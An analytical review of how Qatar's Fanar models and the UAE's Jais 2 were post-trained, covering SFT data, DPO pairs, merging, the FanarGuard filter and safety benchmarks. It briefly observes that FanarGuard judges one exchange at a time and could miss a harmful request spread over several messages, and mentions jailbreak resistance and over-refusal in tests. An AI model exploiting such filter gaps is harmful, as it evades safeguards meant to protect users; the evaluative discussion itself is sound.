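Abbas and colleagues found many poor examples even in well-regarded public SFT datasets, because language models had generated much of the data in bulk. They labelled each example by topic, style, complexity and one of 11 capabilities, and had Llama 3.1 models score it against a rubric for that capability. They translated the best examples into Arabic and removed those that no longer made sense, often word riddles and grammar exercises. A final filter removed examples that conflicted with cultural and religious values. About 2.5 million examples in English and Arabic remained.

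Translation left English names, places and customs in the Arabic text. To balance this, the team generated nearly a million new examples with larger open models, using system prompts to request culturally and religiously appropriate answers. Several models answered each prompt, and a spell checker rejected Arabic answers with too many errors. Llama 3.1 405B then scored the rest from 1 to 10, and those with at least 8 were compared in pairs until one remained. The model also gave characters English names in Arabic stories, so the team searched its data for the 100 most common English male and female names and regenerated about 30,000 answers, which largely fixed the problem.

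Smaller sets covered Islamic questions and answers, poetry, humour and grammar. A vendor supplied dialogues in dialect, and experts wrote examples on controversial Islamic issues. Abbas and colleagues don't give sizes for these sets, so the share of religious and dialect data is unknown.

When the team mixed all this data, the model got worse at tasks that depend on culture and values, so the team moved those tasks to a second SFT stage with a lower learning rate. They report that two stages beat a single one in benchmarks and user tests, but they give no scores.

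| Stage | Examples | Learning rate, Star | Learning rate, Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, stage 1 | 3.6 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SFT, stage 2 | 834,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DPO | 250,000 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Annealing, SFT | 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Annealing, DPO | 4,000 pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Annealing here means a short final round of training on the best data with the learning rate close to zero. The settings include it for Prime, but Abbas and colleagues write in the text that they applied it only to Star.

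### Who judged the preference pairs

The 250,000 DPO pairs were split evenly between Arabic and English. About 80 per cent were off-policy pairs from three public preference datasets, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar, filtered for quality and values in the same way as the SFT data. The labels apparently came with the datasets, so most of Fanar's preference data reflects the judgments of the people and models behind those datasets, not those of Arab users.

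Fanar itself wrote the answers in the other 20 per cent. The prompts came from the SFT data and from testers' questions whose answers had been disliked. Llama 405B and Gemma 27B scored each answer. A chosen answer needed an average of at least 8 out of 10, and a rejected one had to score between 2 and 6. This rule excludes pairs with close scores and protects against a weakness in ALLaM's data, where nobody verified that the rejected answers were worse.

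Users chose the better answer on nuanced cultural issues. These pairs represent Arab preferences more directly than the rest of the data, but their number is not public. The principles that guided the users are also unclear. Later preference data based on Islamic ethics addresses that question more directly.

The team tested whether a language model could judge Arabic answers. They collected about 700 prompts where users had disliked Fanar's answer and Llama 405B had scored it below 7. Larger models wrote new answers, and Llama chose the best. Five or six users then rated the old and new answers without knowing which one Llama preferred. They agreed with Llama about 87 per cent of the time.

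This test was easy because users had already disliked every old answer, and each new one was the best of several from stronger models. Abbas and colleagues also counted a disagreement only when the old answer got the higher rating, so a tie seems to have counted in Llama's favour. The result supports using Llama to reject clearly bad answers, but it is much weaker evidence that Llama can choose between two decent answers on marriage or religion.

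The testers are better documented than ALLaM's. Between 40 and 250 annotators, mostly Arabic speakers, took part at different stages. The core group grew to 130 people from varied professional and academic backgrounds. At the peak, annotators wrote up to 10,000 prompts a day, and over 90 per cent of the prompts were in Arabic. But Abbas and colleagues don't break the group down by nationality or dialect.

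### What the team learned about DPO

The Fanar team tried four alternatives to DPO, including ORPO, and all of them lowered benchmark scores. This is the most direct reason any developer discussed so far has given for choosing DPO over another method. The team did not report the scores or settings, so it is hard to know whether the alternatives were worse or just poorly tuned. It also did not report a comparison with PPO.

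Abbas and colleagues also found that replacing the reference model every 40,000 pairs improved benchmark results by 1 to 2 per cent. In the DPO loss, $s_c$ and $s_r$ measure movement away from the reference, so each replacement resets both, and the margin between them, to zero. Pairs then regain their full weight, and the model can move further from its SFT version than one fixed reference would allow with the same $\beta$. The paper does not give the value of $\beta$.

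The model also sometimes answered in a different language from the user's. The team traced this to unequal numbers of Arabic and English pairs, which made the model default to the majority language. They fixed this by balancing the two and adding answers in the wrong language as rejected examples. Other bilingual models could have the same problem, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal it.

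As the team added data for new skills, the model began to fail at some mathematics problems and sensitive questions it used to handle well. The annealing round refreshed the old skills by training on a small, balanced set, and it gave the team a quick way to correct answers that users had flagged. It slightly lowered benchmark scores but noticeably reduced the share of answers that users disliked. For Star, that share was about 13 per cent, mostly because of factual errors.

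### Retrieval and routing around the model

Some of Fanar's behaviour comes from outside its weights. The service uses retrieval, which means searching documents for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt. For questions about Islam, Fanar 1.0 searched a curated collection of Islamic texts and retrieved up to 20 of the closest passages. A second model selected the best four, and Fanar wrote an answer based on them. Other retrieval systems handled recent events and biographies, and an optional service checked factual claims against sources.

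The app's religious answers therefore depend on both the texts QCRI selected and how it trained the model, and the model may answer quite differently when its weights are used without the app.

The two Fanar reports conflict on Fanar 1.0's safety filtering and cultural alignment. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues wrote that the platform filtered prompts before they reached the models and checked every response. The 2026 report's comparison of the two generations lists no safety filter for Fanar 1.0. It also describes the first generation's cultural alignment as "SFT-based", although the 2025 report describes preference pairs on cultural issues. The comparison may simply omit older components, but it makes the second generation look more novel than it was.

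### Fanar 2.0 and model merging

Qatar's news agency, QNA (2025), reported the launch of Fanar 2.0 on 9 December 2025. In the post *Fanar 2.0 Released!* (2025), a team member promised open models and a technical report. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes Fanar-27B, a single model that replaces both Star and Prime. It has 27 billion parameters and is built on the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

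QCRI continued the pretraining in three separate runs. One used carefully selected text, one added educational web pages, and one consisted largely of English text paired with Arabic translations. (The headline figure for all this is about 120 billion tokens, but the stages add up to 166 billion.) The team then merged the models, which means averaging their weights one by one:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} = 0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2 + 0.2\,\theta_3$$

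Here $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ are the weights from the three runs. If one weight were 1.0 in the first model, 1.5 in the second and 2.0 in the third, it would be 1.3 in the merged model. Averaging can work because all three models started from the same Gemma weights and changed only slightly. Averaging models trained separately from scratch would normally give a model that outputs nonsense.

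The merged base model scored 66.6 per cent on a set of Arabic benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for the best single run and 63.3 for Gemma. Its English score was almost the same as Gemma's. Merging added about one point in Arabic, but some of that gain may be a selection effect, since the team tried several merging methods and chose one of the component models by experiment.

### From SFT to the final model

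Post-training had four stages, followed by another merge.

| Stage | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,985,215 | General skills, reasoning, dialogue and culture |
| Long-context adaptation | 54,321 | Handling inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens |
| Capability rebalancing | Not given | Recovering skills weakened by the previous stage |
| DPO | 280,000 pairs | Preferences, including cultural ones |
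| Merging | None | Combining three versions of the model |

Abbas and colleagues say they redesigned the pipeline because Fanar 1.0 taught them that data quality and cultural specificity matter more than size. They filtered the public data again with Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger judge, which cut the SFT set by nearly half. The final set is about as large as the old one, so new material must have replaced most of what they removed. They did not test the old and new data on the same model.

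The reason for the rebalancing stage is clearer. Training on long documents made the model worse at some short tasks, so the team trained it again on a small selection of high-quality examples. This stage resembles the annealing in Fanar 1.0, but in Fanar 2.0 it comes before DPO.

QCRI presents Fanar 2.0 as having "no dependency on external AI providers", and QCRI can run Fanar-27B without any outside company. In one passage, Abbas and colleagues write that closed models played only minor supporting roles and that the judges used in post-training were open. However, they list OpenAI's GPT-4o among the models for scoring and filtering training data, so it apparently influenced which data Fanar-27B was trained on. They also used "strong closed-source models" to judge the model during development.

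### Reasoning traces written in Arabic

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. The team first tried translating English traces into Arabic, but the results mixed languages and were of poor quality. It therefore had models reason in Arabic from the start, in four steps:

1. It translated prompts from two public reasoning datasets into Arabic.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, sorted them into 61 categories, and the team kept at most 10,000 per category.
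3. Three Qwen3 reasoning models solved the problems. The team began each trace with an Arabic phrase meaning roughly "Okay, let me try to figure this out", which led the models to continue in Arabic.
4. A larger model compared each final answer with the known solution, and the team kept only the traces that ended correctly.

No Arabic speaker wrote these traces, although Abbas and colleagues call them native. The questions are translations, and Qwen generated the reasoning. Checking the final answer also doesn't catch traces that reach the right number through faulty steps.

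The team used checkable answers only to select examples for SFT, though they would also suit GRPO. Fanar-27B learns to imitate correct solutions by Qwen, whereas with GRPO it would have attempted the problems itself and learned from its mistakes too. Imitation takes less compute and is more stable, but it gives the model no practice in recovering from its own errors.

The published results don't show whether writing the traces in Arabic helped. Testing that would require comparing a model trained on Arabic traces with one trained on translated or English ones. Fanar-27B scored 81.0 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 70.2 for the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2. But Google's own chat version of Gemma 3 scored 88.6, and Qwen3-32B, one of the models that wrote the traces, scored 93.8.

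The team also taught Fanar-27B selective thinking, the ability to answer with or without visible reasoning. Every SFT answer starts with a reasoning section that is either filled in or deliberately left empty. Reasoning is on by default, but developers can switch it off when an application needs a short answer in a fixed format.

### Teaching the model to abstain

The team used an earlier version of Fanar-27B to find factual questions it answered wrongly. When the whole answer was invented, they replaced it with an admission that the model didn't know. When only part was wrong, they rewrote the answer and added a pointer to reliable sources.

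The team then added examples of self-verification. In these, the model gives a first answer, asks itself a related question and answers it, revises the first answer if necessary, checks whether the answers agree, and then responds or abstains. Some of the first answers are false, and training on them would teach the model the errors. The team therefore masked the false parts, as SFT masks the user's prompt, and trained only on the checking and the decision.

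This is a sensible design, but its measured effect appears small. On an outside suite of safety tests, Fanar-27B scored 59.5 on hallucination, slightly above Google's Gemma 3 chat model at 58.3 but well below Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 72.1. The team doesn't compare scores with and without the self-verification data.

QCRI had kept Quranic verses out of Fanar's training data but found in user logs that the model quoted them anyway. Fanar's team therefore taught the model to put markers around every verse so that the platform could check the wording before showing the answer. Jais's developers had instead told their hosted model not to write verses at all.

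### The new preference stage

For DPO, the team combined public preference data with synthetic pairs. It sorted answers that users had flagged in the live service into themes and turned the themes into prompt templates. Models then generated an appropriate and an inappropriate answer to each resulting prompt. The team also paired disliked answers from the logs with improved ones. Its cultural material includes family life, public conduct, religious traditions and political sensitivities.

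Because ordinary chat models often refuse to write offensive text, the team produced rejected answers using models without safety training, including several from the Dolphin series. This gives a clear contrast, but the chosen and rejected answers may also differ in vocabulary, length and style, so DPO might reward differences unrelated to culture. The size of this risk is unclear because the team does not report the on-policy share for Fanar 2.0, which was about 20 per cent in Fanar 1.0.

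Several language models scored the answers, and each chosen answer had to score at least one point higher than the rejected answer paired with it. Abbas and colleagues don't report a new study of whether these models' scores agree with Arabic speakers' judgments. Human influence comes mainly through users' complaints, which are good evidence of what annoyed the people who complained, but not of what Arabs in general prefer.

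The team used DPO, with no PPO or GRPO stage, because DPO was stable and needed less computing power than reinforcement learning. QCRI may revisit this choice for the next generation. The institute's director, Ahmed Elmagarmid, promised Fanar 3.0 for December 2026, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

The team made the final Fanar-27B by taking a weighted average of three post-trained versions: the main DPO model (40 per cent), an SFT model focused on reasoning (40 per cent) and another DPO model included for robustness (20 per cent). The SFT model apparently had no preference training. If both DPO models were trained from it, the merge would keep only about three fifths of the change that DPO made to the weights. The team may have intended this to protect reasoning from damage by DPO. Abbas and colleagues give scores for the separate models in the pretraining merge but not in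 this one, so its benefit is unproven.

### What Fanar inherits from Gemma

Fanar-27B starts from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B rather than the chat version, so it inherits Gemma's knowledge and language skills but not Google's chat and safety training. Fanar Prime also seems to start from a base version, although Abbas and colleagues (2025) once call the chat version of Gemma 2 its starting point.

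Google's alignment still influences Fanar indirectly through its training data, though nobody has measured by how much. Gemma's chat model wrote some of the prompts and answers for Fanar 2.0 and helped score them, along with models from Alibaba, Meta and others. Answers that Gemma would rate as unhelpful or unsafe were less likely to be kept.

Comparing Fanar-27B with Google's chat version is useful because both grew from the same base model.

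| Test | Fanar-27B | Gemma 3 27B, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic cultural alignment (QCRI's own test) | 4.32 | 3.34 |
| Arabic conversation (QCRI's own test) | 9.25 | 9.77 |
| ArabicMMLU | 74.7 | 72.2 |
| ACVA | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| MT-Bench, English | 6.12 | 7.24 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 59.7 | 48.0 |
| Safety and alignment | 86.5 | 92.8 |

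QCRI's extra training appears to have improved Arab cultural fit and knowledge but somewhat weakened conversation and instruction following. The cultural result should be treated with caution because the team built the test and consulted it after every training stage, but a gap of almost one point is large. ALLaM-7B came second with 4.10, while Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters trained from scratch, scored 3.30, about the same as Gemma. These scores fit the earlier evidence that cultural behaviour depends more on alignment data than on model size or Arabic pretraining.

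The safety results are mixed as well. Fanar-27B scored 72.6 overall, two points higher than Gemma, mainly because it was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and showed less bias. But it scored lowest of the nine models tested on the part of the suite called "Safety & Alignment", so it is hard to accept Abbas and colleagues' description of that score as evidence of strong safeguards.

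The gains over Fanar 1.0 also do not show that the new pipeline is better. Fanar's score on MMLU questions translated into Arabic rose from 58.3 to 67.4, but the model tripled in size, and Gemma's chat version already scored 67.7.

### FanarGuard, a filter for safety and cultural fit

In Fanar 2.0, QCRI supplements the model's training with FanarGuard, which checks both what users write and what the platform returns. Its main version has 4 billion parameters and builds on an Arabic adaptation of Gemma 3 4B. Given a prompt and a response, it predicts two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural alignment. Abbas and colleagues give a recipe for Caribbean rum cake as an example of a response that is safe but culturally misaligned. The operator sets the score below which the system blocks a response.

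The balanced dataset has 468,000 prompt-response pairs with safety scores and 434,000 with cultural scores, in Arabic and English. The team used about 80 per cent for training. They took most of the safety examples from public datasets and translated them into Arabic with Google Translate, because language models often refuse to translate dangerous text.

The cultural data covers topics where the team expected Arab and Western answers to differ sharply, such as polygamy, male guardianship, inheritance, apostasy, abortion, secularism and homosexuality. The team drew its starting list from complaints by Fanar's users. Models answered each prompt under two system prompts, one with instructions to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values, including Islamic, Christian and Jewish traditions, and the other with instructions to follow "contemporary Western liberal democratic values". LLM judges then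 scored the answers. The team averaged their safety scores but took the lowest cultural score, so a low score from one judge was enough to mark an answer as culturally inappropriate.

The judges' instructions favour deference to regional norms over neutrality. An answer gets a 3 if it "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" and a 5 if it upholds religious and family values. A fair summary of both sides in a debate on inheritance law could therefore score two points below an answer that defends the traditional position. The team did not try to model differences between Arab societies, although countries and families disagree on several of these topics. Under the safety instructions, judges also consider Arab culture and Islamic values, so the two scores overlap.

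To compare the filter with human judgment, the team collected 1,008 culturally sensitive prompts, mostly from user complaints, and 1,448 answers. Three annotators with doctorates in the social sciences scored the answers. Two lived in Egypt and one in Sudan; none lived in the Gulf, where QCRI is based, or in the Levant or the Maghreb.

| Compared with human scores | Average error | ICC |
|---|---|---|
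| Each annotator | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Average LLM judge | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Best LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| FanarGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.54 |

*FanarGuard* claims that its filter agrees with human annotators better than they agree with one another. The average errors support this slightly, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how consistently raters score the same items, shows the opposite. The comparison also favours the filter, because each annotator was compared with the average of the other two, while the filter was compared with the average of all three, which is less noisy. A fairer conclusion is that the small filter did about as well as a judge model 18 times its size, and somewhat worse than a person.

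In an ablation, versions of the filter trained only on safety examples reached an ICC of just 0.13 and 0.15 on the same test. This is good evidence that the cultural data helped. General safety training evidently does not teach a filter to recognise what these annotators found culturally offensive.

The same test shows why QCRI wanted a filter. Annotators scored about 20 per cent of the answers from Fanar-1-9B and ALLaM-7B below 3, compared with 30 to 37 per cent of those from general-purpose models. Failures should be much rarer in ordinary use, because these prompts were unusually hard and many had already produced complaints.

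On five public safety benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter FanarGuard had an average F1 score of 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic translation. WildGuard, a leading English filter, scored 0.86 in English but only 0.57 in Arabic, which is a strong argument against protecting an Arabic service with an English filter. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than FanarGuard in Arabic, at 0.83. Its advantage was largest on HarmBench, which includes prompts written to defeat safety training. PolyGuard scored 0.85 there and FanarGuard 0.73. FanarGuard judges one exchange at a time, so it could miss a harmful request spread over several messages.

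## Jais 2 and its conflicting accounts of preference training

MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras released Jais 2 in December 2025 as two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained both from scratch on 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The earlier Jais models had no reported preference training. The team used DPO for Jais 2, as SDAIA did for ALLaM and QCRI did for Fanar.

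The technical report *Jais 2* lists GRPO among the training stages in some places, but states in a footnote that the released models were not trained with it. It also describes the preference stage as guided by human preferences, although a language model did the judging.

### Continued pretraining and SFT

The team began post-training by continuing to pretrain the base models for two epochs on a new corpus with a "50% replay" of the original data, which presumably means that old text made up half the mixture. The new data contained curated Arabic collections and synthetic material such as textbook-style passages, mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions with explanations. The team chose some of this material after trial SFT runs exposed weak areas. Like ALLaM 34B, the models were therefore trained on test-like tasks before SFT, so their exam scores can't be credited to SFT or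 DPO alone.

SFT ran for three epochs on more than 20 million pairs, about twice as many as the first Jais had and five times as many as Fanar 2.0. The team combined rewritten examples from the old Jais set, public Arabic datasets, and synthetic data in both languages. Where Arabic data was scarce, it translated English examples. The team doesn't explain how it rewrote the old examples or whether it changed the prompts as well as the answers. The omission matters because most of the old Arabic pairs were machine translations of English ones.

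The team made many of the new Arabic examples by filling templates with existing data. It turned 612,916 pairs of translated sentences into requests for translation between dialects, MSA and English, and 624,000 labelled sentences into questions about which dialect a sentence was in. It did much the same with summaries, recipes and poems. It also had large SFT sets in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic from its earlier work on dialect models. Jais 2 therefore has far more dialect data than the first Jais had, though a model that can identify or translate a dialect has not necessarily learned when to answer in it.

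The Jais 2 team included a few thousand SFT examples to teach the model to prioritize system prompts, which probably helped with the safety prompt the team tested later. It also generated many prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required length or keyword. Instruction following stopped improving as the team added more SFT data, and the team concluded that SFT alone was not enough for complex instructions. It published no curve or scores for this, so readers can't tell where the plateau began or whether different data might have shifted it.

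### A disclaimer on answers about Islam

The team prepared 150,890 SFT examples for questions about Islam, less than 1 per cent of the total, and attached a disclaimer to each about the purpose and limits of an AI-generated answer. Because the disclaimer is part of the training answers, the model should tend to produce it even when someone runs the downloaded weights without a system prompt. Fanar's safeguard for religious answers, retrieval from a curated collection of texts, works only inside QCRI's service.

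Users can't tell from a fixed disclaimer which answers to doubt, and the 70-billion-parameter model's reliability varied widely by topic. It answered 89.1 per cent of the team's own 1,000 multiple-choice questions on Islamic jurisprudence correctly, the best result among the models tested. On 1,000 questions about Islamic inheritance, it scored 39.1 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. When the team asked it whether recipes complied with religious rules on food and fasting, it got only half of the questions right, compared with 82.6 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

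### Where the preferred answers came from

The preference data consisted of more than 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following, among other subjects. The team built it in four steps:

1. It took seed data from public preference collections.
2. It rewrote the prompts into what it considered better instructions.
3. It had its own model answer them, a step it calls self-play.
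4. It gave each prompt and answer to "a frontier LLM", which criticised the answer and supplied a preferred one.

In these pairs, the rejected answer seems to come from Jais 2 and the chosen answer from the frontier model. The judge therefore did more than the LLM judges in AceGPT's pipeline, which only chose between two answers from the model being trained. The team does not say how many of the 200,000 pairs came from this procedure and how many kept the original answers from the public collections.

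This method is simple and gives each pair a clear contrast, but the chosen and rejected answers differ in every way that the frontier model differs from Jais 2, including facts, length, layout and tone. DPO rewards all of these differences, so Jais 2 in effect learns to write more like the stronger model. The team does not report checking that the new answer was better. If Jais 2 had already answered well, the frontier model might only have rephrased the answer, and DPO would then have penalised a good reply. ALLaM's pairs had the same weakness, but people had at least approved the chosen answers.

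*Jais 2* doesn't name the frontier model, so readers can't tell whose idea of a good Arabic answer Jais 2 learned, or whether the same company's models later graded the results. The paper does name the models used for some other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleaned the recipe data, GPT-4o sorted symbols for a test of dream interpretation, and GPT-5 judged the safety tests.

The team also writes that preference alignment steers a model toward human choices and ethical principles, but it describes no human raters who compared answers. Some of the public collections may contain human labels, which would partly support the claim. Elsewhere in the project, experts reviewed religious texts for pretraining and native speakers checked the 1,597 questions in the cuisine test, but neither task involved deciding which of two replies an Arab user would prefer. MBZUAI's launch announcement also mentions "continuous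 user feedback" as a support for safety, but the report's description of the DPO data does not mention users.

### What DPO changed

The team reports that DPO improved instruction following in English and Arabic and raised the win rate in "Vicuna evaluations", presumably the same 80 questions on which GPT-4 compared earlier Jais models, but it gives no before-and-after scores. A higher win rate would be unsurprising, because a model trained to imitate a frontier model's answers should score higher with an LLM judge whether or not Arabic speakers notice an improvement.

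The instruction-following results include a puzzle of their own. On Arabic IFEval, a test whose constraints a program can check, the text and the table give different scores for the same models:

| Share of prompts with every constraint met | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 52.97% | 58.17% |
| Jais 2 70B | 62.87% | 66.58% |

Nothing in the report indicates that the two columns show results before and after DPO, although the team says DPO improved this skill. The text may describe an older checkpoint (a saved version of the model), or the team may have rerun the test with different settings and updated only the table. Both sets of scores are far above the 22.5 per cent of two Jais chat models of about 7 billion parameters from 2024. The team had replaced almost the entire pipeline, so that gain could have come from any part of it.

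### A learning rate that is hard to compare

The team searched for the best DPO settings and chose a learning rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 160 and a β of 0.1. With 200,000 pairs, one pass through the data would take about 1,250 updates. In describing DPO, the team does not say how many passes it made.

The β is the same as ALLaM's, but the learning rate is 44 times ALLaM's starting rate and 400 times the rate in Fanar 1.0's main DPO stage. Taken at face value, a rate this high would probably damage the model.

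The explanation may be the way the team scaled its learning rates. It used maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting weights to a model's width, so that settings found on a small model also work on a large one. The team tuned a small model with a hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) of 256. The hidden size of the 70-billion-parameter model is 7,168, or 28 times larger. Under the usual μP rule for this type of optimiser, most layers of the large model train at the base rate divided by 28. If 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ is a base rate, the rate in those layers would be

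$$4.0 \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{256}{7168} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter model, with a hidden size of 3,328, the same calculation gives about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. These values are still higher than ALLaM's 9 × 10⁻⁷, but they no longer look strange. The team explicitly describes its pretraining rate of 0.0248 as a base rate, and that number also looks far too high before the same division. However, the team doesn't say whether it scaled the DPO rate too, so copying the published number into an ordinary training setup would be risky.

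### Whether the released models had GRPO

Four passages in the 2026 version of the report describe preference training, and they don't agree.

| Passage in *Jais 2* | Account of preference training |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The training stages include DPO and GRPO |
| Training hardware | DPO experiments ran on Cerebras machines; "the last stage of GRPO" ran on Nvidia GPUs |
| Footnote to the overview of post-training | The team tried GRPO but did not use it in the models it released |
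| Chapter on preference alignment | DPO only |

The footnote deserves the most weight because it alone addresses the question directly. There, the team writes that GRPO "was not used in the models we are releasing" and that the report will therefore not discuss it. The passage on hardware is compatible with this if the GPU run was an experiment. The introduction is harder to reconcile with the footnote, since in it the team credits DPO and GRPO together with "ensuring robust instruction-following and safety alignment".

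Cerebras's post on the release lists alignment as the last of five stages of development, which confirms that a separate stage followed SFT. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do*, the model was trained and runs entirely on Cerebras hardware. If that is literally true, the GRPO stage on GPUs can't have been part of the released model. But a newspaper's summary of a launch is weak evidence about a single stage of training, especially when one of the partners makes the hardware.

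The team may have planned to release a model trained with GRPO, written the introduction, and then changed its mind. An uneven revision could have left the old list of stages in place. The team did revise the text between versions. The December 2025 overview of *Jais 2* called the models "the most capable and culturally aligned Arabic LLMs to date", while the later version limits its claims to the benchmarks it reports.

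The conflicting statements may instead describe two different models. The footnote covers the released models, but the team also runs a Jais 2 chat app. If the app used a version trained further with GRPO, both statements could be true. This is only a guess, since the team says the app runs Jais 2 70B and doesn't mention any difference from the released version.

The team had found that more SFT did not improve instruction following, and GRPO suits this problem because a program can check whether an answer has the required number of words. A GRPO run would have been useful evidence for other Arabic developers whether it succeeded or failed, but the team does not describe the prompts, rewards or results, or explain why it left GRPO out.

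### Teaching the model to explain offensive language

The team describes three kinds of safety work: data preparation, SFT and a system prompt. It doesn't mention a separate moderation filter, although the hosted version of the first Jais had classifiers and keyword lists. Someone who downloads Jais 2 can therefore reproduce the published safeguards by adding the system prompt.

The work described under "data preparation" supplies SFT examples. The team gathered 30 public datasets of offensive Arabic, inspected them by hand and dropped the unreliable ones, which left 205,125 examples. It then merged their labels into one scheme, in which offensive text can be general, obscene or hateful, and hate speech has subtypes for race, religion, ideology, disability, social class and gender.

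The first Jais team had used labels like these to train classifiers. For Jais 2, a language model received each sentence with its label and explained in MSA why the sentence was or was not offensive. It also flagged labels it judged to be wrong, and the team discarded those examples. The final set has 136,393 examples, a third fewer than before cleaning. Because the model had to justify a label it was given, the check probably caught obvious errors better than doubtful ones.

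These examples teach Jais 2 to judge a sentence when a user asks about it, but not how to respond when a user asks for an insult. The next set was designed for requests like that.

### Rules for politically sensitive questions

The team generated 116,000 question-answer pairs on risky subjects, about 50,000 on general risks and 66,000 on regional ones. Together with the explanations of offensive language, these pairs make up a little over 1 per cent of the SFT data. Safety examples made up about half a per cent of the first Jais's SFT set.

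The team based its choice of subjects on the Arabic LLM Safeguard Evaluation, a 2025 safety benchmark. Yuxia Wang and Preslav Nakov, who co-wrote the benchmark, are also core contributors to Jais 2. The team kept the benchmark's five general risk types, such as misinformation and malicious use, and divided its eight regional types into 25 narrower ones, including electoral integrity, labour migration, megaprojects, assassinations and religious conflicts. The questions are often hostile or accusatory because the team wanted the model to learn to stay calm under attack. Naming these topics is a clear improvement in disclosure over the first Jais, whose developers did not say which topics they treated as sensitive.

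Each risk type came with instructions for the model that wrote the answers. In the published examples, an answer about a sovereignty dispute should be balanced, but it should also fairly represent "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" and emphasise sovereignty and stability. An answer about social inequality should mention relevant government programmes and explain the reasons for official policy, while also recognising marginalised groups' views "if supported by data". The model must refuse if it can't follow the instructions safely and accurately.

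Many of these rules are sensible, and balance is a reasonable aim for a model used across the region. But some define safety partly as treating governments' positions fairly, which goes well beyond preventing harm. The rules also leave open which country's claims take priority when two Arab states disagree. A user in a disputed border area could reasonably find the "safe" answer partisan.

### A safety test with a revised definition of safe

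The team evaluated Jais 2 on the same benchmark that had supplied its list of risks. The benchmark has about 5,800 Arabic prompts. About 2,700 are general questions translated from Chinese through English and adapted with local names, and 22 native Arabic speakers wrote the other 3,100 about their region. Since the training data followed the benchmark's categories, Jais 2 had an advantage over models whose developers had not prepared for these subjects. The team removed synthetic training examples that were too close to test questions, but the topics still overlap.

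The team also changed the scoring. The original instructions scored regional questions by whether the model refused to answer. The team read a random sample of answers marked unsafe and found many of them harmless, so it also accepted "an unbiased, politically correct response" that attacks none of the parties. It also replaced the original judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. Accepting neutral answers is sound, because a test that rewards only refusal favours unhelpful models. However, the team doesn't report how many answers it read or how often it disagreed with the judge. It scored all the models by the new rules, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with the benchmark's original results.

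Other parts of the scoring still favour official positions. One published criterion for regional issues is whether the response confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms its historical claims. An even-handed account of a border dispute could meet the first criterion and fail this one. GPT-5 judged each regional answer twice, once from a governmental perspective and once from an oppositional one. This should reveal some of the bias, but it can't show whose narrative is right.

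The table gives the share of safe answers, along with accuracy on AraSafe, a set of about 24,000 prompts that models had to classify as safe or harmful.

| Model | General | Regional, governmental | Regional, oppositional | AraSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 80.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 87.9 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 88.2 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 92.2 |
| ALLaM-7B | 85.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 45.0 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
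| Jais 70B (2024, adapted from Llama 2) | 80.6 | 90.5 | 97.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 94.9 |

Despite its tailored training data, Jais 2 did not lead on any of these measures. Fanar-1-9B scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 on all four. The larger Jais 2 did worse than its predecessor on three, and slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version on both regional measures. One possible reason, which the scores alone can't confirm, is that a more capable model gives fuller answers, and each extra claim gives the judge something else to object to.

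AraSafe is a poor guide to how models behave because it has them classify prompts rather than answer them. ALLaM scored 45.0 per cent, and 45 per cent of the prompts are labelled safe, so it probably labelled almost every prompt safe. Yet its other scores show that it usually answered sensitive questions acceptably. If the team had asked the models to answer AraSafe's harmless prompts, it could have measured how often they refused without good reason.

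### What the safety prompt achieved

The final measure is a system prompt in Arabic and English. It is the only part of Jais 2's safety work whose effect the team tested directly, by running the benchmark with and without it. The table below shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers, % | 8B, no prompt | 8B, with prompt | 70B, no prompt | 70B, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19.2 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
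| Regional, governmental | 9.8 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Regional, oppositional | 5.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 11.3 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 4.4 |

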